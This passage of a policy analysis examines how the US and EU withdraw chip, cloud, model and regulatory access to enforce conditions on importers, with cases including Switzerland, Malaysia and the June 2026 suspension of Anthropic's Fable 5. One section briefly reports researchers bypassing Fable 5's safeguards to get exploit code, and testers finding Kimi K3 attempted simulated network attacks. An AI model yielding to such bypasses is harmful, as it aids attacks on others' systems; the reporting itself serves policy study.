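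IDPC's *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework* (2025), a notice from Malta's data regulator, explains that the General Court confirmed only that American protection was adequate on the date when the Commission adopted its decision. This limitation matters a great deal for the judgment's durability. Nash points out that the judgment relied on an American oversight board from which President Trump had since dismissed three members, leaving too few for it to open new investigations. The General Court couldn't take the dismissals into account.

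Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds. In two of them, Latombe argues that the rules on appointing and dismissing the review court's judges don't make it independent, and that an executive order can't create a tribunal "previously established by law". The other two concern bulk collection without prior approval and the president's power to secretly add new purposes for it. The appeal was still pending in mid-November 2026.

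The framework also relies on the FTC's independence, which has weakened. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court upheld President Trump's dismissal of an FTC commissioner without cause. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework, and EU law requires an independent authority to oversee data protection. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, published by noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, counts 259 references to the FTC in the European Commission's decision. noyb called on the Commission to withdraw the decision in an orderly way.

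The Commission hasn't done so. The European Data Protection Board asked it in July to review the framework, noting that the decision explicitly mentions limits on the president's power to remove FTC commissioners. Duball reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that a Commission official said in November that the matter was under "ongoing assessment" and that she was confident the framework would survive. Her American counterpart argued that the FTC still has the power and duty to enforce companies' commitments, and that complaints go through several other stages before they reach it.

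That defence is reasonable but limited. The FTC's continuing legal powers don't help much when a president wants the agency to leave a favoured company alone, which is when independence matters most. Almost five months after the ruling, the Commission had neither suspended nor amended its decision, even though that decision described the protection against dismissal.

More than 3,700 organisations now take part in the framework, so the Commission would cause a lot of disruption by ending it. According to *EU adequacy assessments*, trade considerations influenced the Commission's past approvals. They also make it reluctant to withdraw one. The Court of Justice doesn't negotiate trade deals or answer to exporters, so it can carry out a threat that the Commission would rather not carry out. American negotiators had to satisfy the judges as well as the Commission, and after 2020 they had good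 reason to believe the judges would act.

Chip licensing has no equivalent to this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the conditions, decides whether a buyer has broken them and chooses the penalty. American export control law exempts most of these decisions from ordinary court review. A campaigner who discovered that a licensed data centre had dropped its security checks could complain to BIS but couldn't make it act. An importer that lost its licence for political reasons would struggle to get the licence restored in court.

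### Five countries that lost credit rating equivalence

The Commission has been more willing to revoke access when little business depended on it. In July 2019 it repealed its decisions recognising the credit rating rules of Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore as equivalent to the EU's. Those countries had declined to meet the stricter standard the EU set in 2013.

This was revocation for cause, although the five countries hadn't weakened their rules. A chip importer could end up in the same position, because security that seems sufficient for today's models may be too weak for those of 2030. A supplier has good reason to raise its standard as the danger grows, but importers need time to adjust, and the five governments had years to do so.

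The Commission announced the test and then applied it, so the threat was believable and q in the formula was close to one. But L was close to zero because no agency in the five countries was using the access at stake.

India's clearing houses also lost EU recognition because their regulators refused inspections. In that case, the loss was large enough to bring both sides back to negotiate.

### The Swiss stock exchange

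The Commission used equivalence differently against Switzerland. In December 2017 it recognised Swiss stock exchanges for only one year, although it had found that Swiss rules met its standard. It made any extension depend on progress on a wider treaty about how Switzerland would follow EU market law and settle disputes. It extended recognition by six months at the end of 2018, then let it lapse on 30 June 2019 because Switzerland had not approved the treaty.

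The lapse mattered because of an EU rule on where investment firms could trade shares. If a share was regularly traded on EU venues, an EU firm had to trade it there or on a foreign exchange that the Commission recognised. Shares in large Swiss companies such as Nestlé were traded in London, which was still in the EU, as well as in Zurich. Without recognition of the Swiss exchange, a broker in Frankfurt would have had to trade Nestlé shares in London or on another EU venue, and the Swiss exchange would have lost much of its business.

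Switzerland had prepared a response:

1. In late 2018 the Swiss government created a requirement for foreign venues to get permission before trading the shares of Swiss companies.
2. When the EU's recognition lapsed, it refused this permission to venues in the EU.
3. EU venues stopped trading Swiss shares from 1 July 2019.
4. Because no EU venue now traded these shares regularly, the EU rule no longer covered them.
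5. The broker in Frankfurt could legally send its Nestlé orders to Zurich.

Before July 2019, roughly 30% of trading in Swiss shares took place on EU venues, mostly in London. Afterwards, almost all exchange trading in them took place in Switzerland. The EU's attempt to put pressure on the Swiss exchange had instead given it most of its competitors' business in those shares.

Switzerland ended the negotiations in May 2021 without signing the treaty. Britain, which had left the EU, had recognised the Swiss exchanges that February, and London venues started trading Swiss shares again. In 2024 the EU changed its law so that the trading rule no longer covered Swiss shares. Switzerland lifted its ban on EU venues the following year.

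This is the clearest case of withdrawal for an unrelated reason, since no change in Swiss stock market regulation would have satisfied the Commission. A country that watched the dispute could reasonably conclude that good financial rules would not protect its access if it quarrelled with the EU over migration or state aid.

The Commission showed resolve by carrying out its threat. But the Swiss government had found a way to avoid the damage, and most of the harm fell on the EU's own trading venues. Chip importers would find such a defence harder to arrange. Switzerland could use its law to control where people traded its companies' shares, but a country that loses access to Nvidia's chips can't replace them by changing its law.

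### What a supplier can still withdraw after delivering chips

A chip supplier has less power over chips it has already delivered than over future ones. An operator with 100,000 installed H100s can lose its licence and still run all of them the next day. BIS can fine or blacklist the operator, but it has no switch to turn the chips off, and Nvidia opposes building one. BIS's November 2026 rule reflects this limit. Operators that keep renting to Chinese companies without the necessary licence risk losing only future chips.

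Future deliveries are therefore the main thing a supplier can withhold. Withholding them hurts a company that intends to double its computing power every year far more than a ministry that only wants to keep its existing services running. The threat also weakens with each large shipment, because the buyer already has more of what it wanted.

Withholding spare parts works slowly. If 5% of an operator's chips failed each year and it couldn't replace any of them, it would still have about 77% after five years. The operator could lose capacity faster if the supplier also withheld networking equipment or cooling parts, since one missing component can idle many chips. An operator that expected to be cut off could stockpile spares.

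Software updates are another form of continuing support that a supplier could withdraw. Drivers and other installed programs would keep working without updates, though newer AI models may run slowly on them or not at all. But updates also fix security flaws, so a supplier that withheld them to punish poor security would make the data centre easier to break into. This could put any American company's model weights stored there at greater risk.

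Cloud service is far easier to withdraw than chips. The provider owns the machines and can close a customer's account within minutes, which stops everything the customer was running. It can also cut off one customer without affecting the others, whereas when BIS refuses to license more chips for a data centre, it also penalises tenants that did nothing wrong. A provider can see who uses an account and how much, so it may notice some breaches without sending an inspector abroad.

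The supplier's control still depends partly on where the data centre is. If an American provider's data centre is in Abu Dhabi, the provider can lock out customers remotely, but the local government controls the site. Running the cloud service from Virginia gives the supplier much firmer control, but it also gives foreign customers more reason to worry about depending on it.

Access to a finished model is the easiest kind to withdraw. A customer who uses a model over the internet has neither the chips nor the weights, so they cannot keep running it after the developer ends the service. Models with published weights are the exception, since a user who has downloaded one can keep running it.

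### The models that foreign users lost in June 2026

In June 2026, the United States showed how quickly it could cut off access to AI models. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of organisations doing defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, the US government sent the company an export control order. It barred any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

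In *Emergency Pod*, Schneider (2026) discussed the legal mechanism with Chris McGuire, a former American AI and chip policy official. BIS had sent an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. The letter covered foreigners living in the United States because export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export to their home country.

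Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models remained available. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that less capable models, including other companies', found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same demonstration in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It still worked with the government to train a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of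 cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to both models on 1 July. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, the company agreed to search for security weaknesses itself, tell officials about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models.

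Foreign customers lost access without warning for almost three weeks. *Sovereign by necessity?* says that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy. The immediate harm was probably modest for most of them, because they could fall back on Anthropic's older models or on competitors' models. It would have been greater for a security team that relied on abilities only the newest models had. The same paper argues that the episode demonstrated a dependence on American models that had previously been theoretical.

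These customers lost access for reasons unrelated to anything they had done. A bank in Toronto that had followed every term of its contract lost Fable 5 because somebody else had found a flaw in the product. The bank could not have kept its access by improving its security or regained it sooner by promising good conduct.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic itself lost access for cause. The government acted on a real bypass of a safety measure and restored access after the company fixed it, which looks like a safety recall. But the government had published no standard that the model failed, and it gave the company no time to fix the flaw before the order took effect. Anthropic argued that recalling every company's models over such narrow bypasses would essentially stop all new releases.

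Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an opinion piece, called the result arbitrary and suggested that the real motive was the administration's long feud with Anthropic over military uses of its models. McGuire took the security problem more seriously, though he also mentioned the animosity between the company and the government. The government's willingness to accept a technical fix counts somewhat against the idea that it only wanted to harm Anthropic, but doesn't explain why it gave no warning. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a "fragile truce".

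The withdrawal produced some safety measures. Besides the new filter, Anthropic promised to give government evaluators early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to notify officials of serious bypasses, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments are closer to a duty to evaluate models than anything BIS has published for chip importers. But some of this cooperation already existed, because Anthropic had been working with the government on testing for almost two years. The promises also bind an American developer, and its foreign customers get a more heavily tested product without adopting any standard themselves.

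McGuire pointed out that the order kept Canadians from using the models, while loopholes still let Chinese companies obtain the chips that run such models. An importer would have learned little from the two policies about how to stay on good terms with Washington.

The rules for the next case are also unclear to outsiders. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finalised a framework for frontier models in early August 2026 but did not publish it. Chip policy has been unpredictable too. The government stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply.

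### Which threats a supplier would carry out

For a threat to work, carrying it out must hurt the importer, and the supplier must be willing to accept the harm to itself. The table compares the forms of withdrawal on both counts. The ratings are judgements based on the cases above, but nobody has yet publicly tested withholding chips, parts or cloud service from an importer that broke a safety or security condition.

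| What the importer loses | How soon it hurts | Cost to the supplier's side | Credibility as a penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data adequacy | At once in law; gradually in practice, because contracts can replace it | High: thousands of organisations face legal uncertainty | High when a court decides, low when the Commission does; weak against a single company |
| Financial equivalence | Usually after months of notice | Low for credit ratings; high for clearing | High where little business is at stake |
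| Future chips | Months or years | Lost sales, unless other buyers take the chips | Fairly high for one company; lower for a close partner |
| Spare parts and updates | Months or years | Low in sales, but weaker security at the site | Moderate |
| Cloud service | Minutes or days | Lost revenue and nervous customers elsewhere | High for one customer; low for a whole country |
| Access to a model | Hours | High if the developer has to switch off everybody | Shown for a flaw in the model; untested for a customer's breach |

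Refusing to export more chips currently loses Nvidia fewer sales than it might seem. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a shortage of AI chips, and while that lasts, Nvidia can sell a refused order to another customer. It will lose more sales if supply catches up with demand. Political interests can make a refusal harder even before then. The United Arab Emirates has promised enormous investments in the United States and helps it against Iran, so American officials would think hard before cutting off G42 over a failed staff-vetting check.

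They might well impose a smaller penalty, such as having BIS delay the next 5,000 chips until the company had fixed the problem. This would harm both sides much less than ending the relationship. The threat of a smaller penalty is more believable for ordinary breaches, and the importer still has something to lose if it offends again. This works only if BIS approves chips in instalments. The first approvals for G42 and Humain were small enough to allow it, but the July 2026 exemption removed the limit on G42's imports.

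Cloud providers could use graduated penalties more easily. After a breach, a provider might reduce a customer's capacity by a tenth, then by half, and restore it the day an auditor confirmed the fix. Fast restoration matters as much as fast withdrawal, because a customer that expects to stay cut off after fixing a breach has less reason to fix it.

Importers would also need to tell a penalty from a political decision. This was fairly easy with the 2019 credit rating withdrawals, because there was a published standard, an assessment of each country and time to change the law. Anthropic, however, received a private letter without specific reasons, and its foreign customers received nothing from the government. BIS could publish the condition an importer had broken, any evidence that wasn't secret and the steps that would restore access. This would make political withdrawals easier to spot,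 which may be why a government would prefer not to publish its reasons.

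## Why importers accept conditions, resist them or turn to other suppliers

A buyer has to decide whether the conditions are worth accepting before a supplier has any access to withdraw. It can sign and then comply or cheat, press for better terms, or buy elsewhere. Its choice depends on how badly it needs American chips, how burdensome the conditions are, how good the alternatives are and how likely it is to lose access even if it complies.

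### When accepting conditions pays

Let V be the value of access to the importer and C the cost of complying. A is the value of its best alternative, which might be Chinese chips, rented computing power or doing without. The chance of losing access despite complying is r, and L is the loss if that happens, for example from broken contracts and half-empty server halls. The importer accepts when

(1 − r)V − rL − C ≥ A

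With invented values of V = 100, C = 10 and L = 40, an importer whose alternative is worth 60 accepts as long as r is no higher than about 21%. If the alternative is worth 80, the limit drops to about 7%. In this example, making the alternative a third more valuable cuts the political risk the importer will tolerate by two-thirds.

The formula assumes that an importer has no alternative it can use right away if it loses access. If it could switch at once, it would tolerate a higher risk of losing access, about 38% with an alternative worth 60 and 17% with one worth 80. Even a buyer that prefers Nvidia therefore has a reason to keep a smaller Chinese system running as well.

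### When keeping the promise pays

Once the chips arrive, the importer could save C by dropping its guards or renting to a forbidden customer. Let d be the chance that the supplier detects this, and w the chance that it then withdraws access. Ignoring r for now, an honest importer ends up with V − C. A cheat keeps the whole of V unless the supplier catches it and cuts it off, in which case it suffers L and falls back on its alternative. Complying pays when

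C ≤ dw(V + L − A)

With the same numbers and an alternative worth 60, dw must be at least 12.5%. This condition is the same as the earlier one for revocation for cause, except that the importer's loss is split into its parts.

| Value of the alternative (A) | Highest r at which the importer accepts | Lowest dw at which it keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36% | 10% |
| 60 | 21% | 12.5% |
| 80 | 7% | 17% |

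The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has only about a dozen officers abroad, so the chance of detection, d, is probably low for anything less visible than a missing rack of servers. If d is 20%, BIS has to withdraw access in at least 62.5% of the cases it detects. If d is below 12.5%, even withdrawing access in every detected case isn't enough.

The supplier also needs a low r to get the importer to comply, as well as to sign. An importer with a 20% chance of losing access whatever it does has less to protect by behaving well, so dw has to rise from 12.5% to about 16%. A government that readily cuts buyers off raises w, but if it also does so over trade or foreign policy, it raises r and may undo the benefit.

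Stricter conditions need stricter enforcement. If C rises from 10 to 30 while the alternative stays at 60, the importer accepts only if r is below about 7%, and dw has to reach 37.5%. A supplier that wants to add model testing to a list of security duties would have to plan for this, especially because testing is harder to check than an inventory.

### What Malaysia accepted and refused

Malaysia had to make this choice in November 2026, when BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to non-American buyers there and in four other countries. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion), or 35.2%, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of the year. *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (CNA, 2026) puts the total since 2021 at nearly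 $100 billion, so V is clearly large.

For many operators, however, the main drawback of complying is losing customers. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that 32% of working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China. The share could reach 63% if every unidentified tenant is Chinese, and it exceeds 45% in both Malaysia and Thailand. These estimates are rough because there are no public data on tenants.

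In the invented numbers, an operator that had to give up 45 of its 100 in value would be left with 55. If it had an alternative worth 60, it would reject the deal even if it were certain to keep its access. But it may not have such an alternative, because its Chinese tenants came to Malaysia for American chips that they can't easily get at home, and would have much less reason to stay for Huawei's chips.

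Operators also have grounds to worry that they could lose supply even if they meet the conditions. *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that Nvidia told local partners it was temporarily suspending shipments, so a company with no Chinese customers might have to wait too. Garcia Herrero expects much to depend on talks between the United States and China before their trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, and a data centre in Johor can't influence those talks by improving its security.

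This uncertainty matters more to data centre owners in Southeast Asia than it would to a large American cloud company. About 84% of the region's data centres rent space to other companies, and their owners rely mainly on bank loans. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective. Projects that depend on Chinese customers, or that have no clear way to comply with the American rules, could struggle to get funding. If so, lenders may enforce some conditions better than BIS can, because a bank can demand proof of compliance before it releases the money.

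The Malaysian government has gone along with most of what the United States asked. On 24 November, American officials blacklisted Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over alleged chip diversion, and six related firms. Malaysia's trade ministry then had its investment agency tell data centres not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven. The trade minister was still asking the United States to explain the licensing requirements and the rules on serving third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026).

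Malaysia would observe a US ban on an American company exporting to China but would keep working with Chinese investors, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said in an interview quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia's China ties* (2026). He called such a ban fair. He also wanted foreign investors to pay for any government help in safeguarding their supply chains, which would shift part of C to them.

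Anwar took the same position in parliament on 1 December on a related demand about chips made in Malaysia. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia is prepared to let the United States require American companies to export those chips only to the US, but will not accept a condition that stops Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. Anwar said "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries.

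In the model, having no other choice means that A is low. The remark isn't conclusive, because politicians like to present concessions as unavoidable, but the government's instructions to data centres are consistent with it. The conditions Malaysia has accepted all concern diversion or trade, and none would require a company to test an AI model.

### How good the Chinese alternative is

A buyer that switches from Nvidia to AMD, Google or Amazon remains under American export law, because those companies are American too. Nvidia dominates the chip market, and five American companies hold most of the world's AI compute. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an April 2026 index which found that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. A buyer that wants a large supply from outside the American system must therefore look mainly to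 China.

Chinese chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. Garcia Herrero's estimates imply that two of them, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590, have only 25% to 45% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. To match 100,000 H100s, a buyer would need 220,000 to 400,000 of these chips, along with the space, power and networking to run them. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train their models largely on Nvidia's chips and use domestic ones more for running finished models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

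Huawei also can't make enough chips. It recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, blaming a tight supply of components. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in one data centre in Inner Mongolia. Chinese companies are so short of computing power that they rent it from abroad. Garcia Herrero cites an Institute for Progress estimate that these rentals make up 23% of China's total computing power. About two-thirds of the rental demand is in Southeast Asia, where Huawei hopes to sell chips.

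ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports Huawei executive Eric Xu's claim that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Even if he is right, this is weak evidence about what a buyer in Brazil or Egypt would choose, because Nvidia can't sell its best chips directly in China and the Chinese government wants companies to buy domestic ones.

The gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips may narrow. Huawei plans to sell the Ascend 960 from 2027 and the 970 from 2028, and promises to double computing power with each generation. If the 950DT has 25% to 45% of an H100's performance, the 970 would have 100% to 180%. Huawei is also linking as many as 100,000 chips into a single cluster, and the Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan thinks such designs are closing the effective gap. Nvidia's chips will also have improved by then, which matters a great deal to a company training a frontier model but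 much less to a ministry that wants to translate documents and answer citizens' questions.

The Malaysian government may become such a customer. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government was leaning towards Huawei's older Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million). No foreign government has yet openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones. Malaysia had signed nothing when the report appeared in September, and the number of chips it would buy was unclear.

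The project's budget is less than 2% of the data-centre and cloud investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. A purchase that small would be a hedge against losing American chips, and could give Malaysia something to bargain with.

Egypt may already be getting that benefit. Huawei is competing to build an AI data centre for the Egyptian government, which prompted the Trump administration to work on a rival offer, according to *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the Bloomberg report. A Chinese bid can improve an importer's terms even if the importer never accepts it. Such a bid also makes it harder for American officials to insist on conditions that Huawei doesn't impose.

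Importers might also avoid the conditions by renting Chinese cloud services. In June 2026, Huawei's cloud business was considering installing Ascend chips in Latin America, as Patrick (2026) reports in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*. Renting would spare a customer the cost of building a data centre and the work of learning to run unfamiliar hardware, but Huawei would still have to obtain the chips.

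The United States has tried to weaken the alternatives to American chips directly. In 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910C chip anywhere in the world could break American export rules. A government that bought these chips to avoid American conditions might therefore face American penalties. Stan notes that no government has yet openly defied the warning. The November 2026 rule also makes it harder for Southeast Asian companies to design their own advanced chips, since manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung need a licence to make them.

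### What open-weight models change

A country doesn't need to train a frontier model if it can download a good one. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in releasing open-weight models, which anyone can copy and run.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. A working service needs more chips, and a national service for millions of users might need thousands. But training a frontier model takes tens of thousands at once, connected by very fast links, whereas an importer can run copies of a finished model on separate, smaller clusters.

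The best open models were still behind the leading American ones in July, at least at hacking. British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. A bank that switched to an open model would therefore have had weaker help in finding its own security flaws, though an office that only wanted summaries of reports might not have noticed a difference.

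Open models therefore raise A for importers that mainly want to use AI, and weaken any condition that depends on importers needing to train it. They raise A less for data-centre companies that earn money by renting out the best hardware. The testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A supplier that sets strict conditions to improve safety could therefore make a ministry's use of AI less safe, if the conditions lead the ministry to choose such a model over a closed one with better safeguards.

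### Complaints about the 2025 tiers

The AI Diffusion Rule annoyed friendly governments before it took effect. India and Israel complained about their exclusion from the most favoured group, according to *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025). The rule also left Switzerland, Poland, Portugal and much of Eastern Europe out of this group. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought these countries posed little risk of smuggling or misuse, and warned that the United States could seriously damage its diplomatic relations if it seemed to be shutting its partners out of AI.

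Part of the problem was that a country couldn't earn a place in the top group through good conduct. A government could negotiate a doubled cap on chip imports, but the rule did not mention promotion. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected India to reach its cap quickly. It would then have had to ask for exceptions, while Belgium and New Zealand needed none. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggested making clear that a country could move up by making a sufficiently attractive offer, without specifying every reform in advance. That would raise V for a cooperative government, but without a published list of reforms, the government would have to guess C.

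American companies wanted the restrictions gone for their own reasons. Oracle urged the government to "flood the zone" with American products. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS decided not to enforce the rule in May 2025 amid protests from both industry and allied governments. It is hard to say which group mattered more, and the new administration disliked the rule anyway. An allied government that objects to its tier might be content with a better one, whereas a chip seller gains from fewer conditions in every tier.

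Some importers can retaliate, as Switzerland did when the EU stopped recognising its stock exchanges. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that if the United States cut off its close allies, Japan and the Netherlands might refuse to help it keep chipmaking equipment out of China. Chinese manufacturers could then catch up faster. Malaysia and Brazil cannot make a comparable threat, so their best answer to unwelcome conditions is to find another supplier or negotiate.

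### Responses to the 2026 measures

The worldwide draft rule of March 2026 drew a different criticism. In a Reuters report by Alper and Nellis, Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at the Institute for Progress, said the draft could help prevent diversion and make the largest AI clusters more secure. But Khan also said the global scope of its licence requirements raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage over allies.

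That suspicion makes conditions harder to accept, because a buyer can budget for guards and audits but not for whatever the supplier may ask for next year. The Commerce Department did little to calm this fear when it said it was discussing how to formalise the approach of its Gulf deals, in which both countries had agreed to invest in the United States.

One idea in the draft would have been fairly easy for buyers to accept. Those buying fewer than 1,000 chips could have avoided needing a licence if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer installed software to stop them being linked into a larger cluster. For a hospital or university needing only a few hundred chips, C might have been close to zero. The software could also have limited cheating without on-site inspections, as long as the buyer couldn't disable it.

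Governments reacted more quietly in November. Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule and talking to American officials about its scope, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). They were also looking for ways to give legitimate businesses trusted access to chips. This looks more like an attempt to lower C and r than a refusal.

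Companies in Singapore and Malaysia have tried to do business with both the United States and China. Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies expects this to become "progressively harder" until they have to choose. EconoTimes objects that the rule sets licensing tests for particular shipments and uses, and doesn't require every company in the region to leave the Chinese market. An operator could, for instance, keep hosting a Chinese online shop's product recommendations but refuse to rent it chips for training models.

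The rule's design may partly explain the milder reaction. Its country-specific licences cover only five countries, and American companies there are largely exempt, so they have less reason to lobby against a rule that burdens their local competitors. Morrison Foerster still urges businesses to comment on the threshold for serving Chinese customers and on how BIS adds linked data centres together. It also thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged.

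### Whether sovereign compute buys independence

Many governments are responding to their dependence by paying for sovereign compute, or data centres under their own control. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) links this spending to American unpredictability and warns middle powers about relying for their security on AI systems they don't control. Two months later, foreign users lost access to two Anthropic models overnight, which strengthened the argument.

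Most of these programmes cannot train frontier models. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that keeping up with the leaders becomes 2 to 3.5 times as expensive every year. At that rate, catching up would cost $8 billion to $43 billion in three years if it cost $1 billion today. According to the paper, smaller states can realistically control where models run, who can use them and what happens to the data.

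This more modest kind of sovereignty usually still needs American chips. A government that moves its work from Microsoft's cloud to a national data centre running on Nvidia chips no longer has to worry that Microsoft will close its account, but it now needs BIS to keep approving deliveries. The move gives it more time to respond to a cut-off, because installed chips keep working, whereas a provider can close a cloud account in minutes.

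Sovereign compute can make a government more willing to sign but less afraid of being caught breaking its promise. Suppose a national data centre reduces L from 40 to 10 in the earlier example, while the alternative is still worth 60. The importer would then accept conditions with r as high as 27%, up from 21%, but dw would have to reach 20%, up from 12.5%, to make it keep its promise.

Buying Huawei chips makes a country less dependent on the United States but dependent on China for parts, software and the next generation of chips. A country could split its purchases, as Malaysia may do, but it would have to pay engineers to maintain two systems. *Sovereign by necessity?* also recommends that smaller states pool computing power in their region and negotiate guarantees of access. A believable guarantee would reduce r directly. The United States might give up very little by offering one, unless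 it wanted to keep the option of cutting off a partner for unrelated reasons.

### Do conditions drive buyers to China?

People who think so argue that restrictions create the demand that a rival needs. In a Center for European Policy Analysis collection of comments by Cytera, Rostoum and others, Cytera describes how Huawei developed its own 5G network technology with massive state support, and expects export controls to speed up China's independence in chips as well. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy similarly argue that if the United States restricted everyone, other importers would have a strong incentive to support Chinese chipmaking as a more reliable source.

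Chatham House adds that better algorithms and smaller models are reducing the advantage of having the best hardware. On this view, American officials are demanding more in return for hardware that importers need less each year.

Cytera's example is a poor guide to Malaysia or Brazil because it concerns China, which had the money, engineers and companies to replace what it couldn't buy. A smaller importer can switch only if China has chips to spare. The argument for staying with American suppliers rests on the shortage of Chinese chips and their lower quality. Chinese AI companies have strong political reasons to buy from Huawei, yet they rent Nvidia chips abroad and train on them when they can. Matthew Eitel, writing in the same collection, says problems with Huawei's chips forced DeepSeek to delay a model.

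At the end of 2026, the evidence favours this second view for buyers who need tens of thousands of advanced chips. The evidence is much less clear for a government that wants a few thousand chips to run already trained models. Huawei's plans for 2027 and 2028 could also change the conclusion for larger buyers.

The Malaysian case is also weaker evidence for the first view than it looks. Bloomberg reported the government's interest in Huawei in September, when Malaysian buyers could usually import American chips without a licence, so existing conditions are very unlikely to have caused that interest. The government may have feared future conditions, or wanted control over its data, a lower price or good relations with Beijing.

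Comparing Brazil and Mexico would help separate these explanations. Huawei was considering Latin America as a market before the November rule, which requires licences for Brazil but doesn't name Mexico. If its sales grew much faster in Brazil after the rule, conditions would be a likely cause. Price, supply or Chinese diplomacy would explain more if sales grew equally in both countries. Researchers would have to allow for earlier trends, because BIS chose the five countries partly for their risk of diversion to China.

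Huawei's order books would also help show why foreign buyers stay with Nvidia. While Huawei has a long waiting list, the shortage of its chips may be the only reason, but if buyers still stay once Huawei can deliver quickly, quality must matter more.

Garcia Herrero suggests watching chip rental prices, Malaysia's server imports, cancelled leases, and whether American cloud companies take the space that Chinese tenants leave. If American companies fill that space, Malaysia could lose its Chinese customers and still have good reason to accept American terms. A signed contract with Huawei would be weaker evidence of a change in suppliers than these figures, since Malaysia could buy Chinese chips for one government project while its private data centres kept ordering far more from Nvidia.

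## Whether licence conditions become national law

National law is the deepest level of compliance and the most likely to outlast a licence. A licence condition can become law either by spreading beyond the licensed site until legislators adopt it, or through direct pressure from the supplier on the government.

### From one data centre to a legislature

Suppose the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licensed chips for one data centre in Jakarta on the condition that it vetted staff and limited how fast data could leave its machines. That condition could spread in four steps:

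1. The operator applies it at its other sites. This is likely for staff vetting and unlikely for building work, since nobody moves a server hall away from the windows without a reason.
2. The operator's suppliers and customers take it on. A cleaning company has to vet its own staff if they enter the server hall, and a bank that has seen good security at one provider may ask the next provider for the same.
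3. Rival operators adopt it to get the same chips. For that they have to be able to read the condition, and BIS has to offer access to anyone who meets it.
4. The legislature makes it general. This is most likely when complying firms want their competitors to bear the same costs, when the whole country could lose access, and when some agency is already able to enforce the rule.

If each step had a 60% chance of following the one before, a figure invented for illustration, only about 13% of site conditions would become national law. Current US policy makes the third step especially hard. The conditions for G42 and Humain are secret, so rivals can't copy them.

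The July 2026 rule for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) weakens the fourth step too. BIS moved the country into its most favoured group, whose members it usually trusts as states. *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (Squire Patton Boggs, 2026) points out that for the UAE, BIS vets particular recipients instead. G42's unlisted competitors can't get the chips without a licence, so G42 has little reason to lobby for a law that would raise its competitors' costs.

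### The Emirati law of 2007

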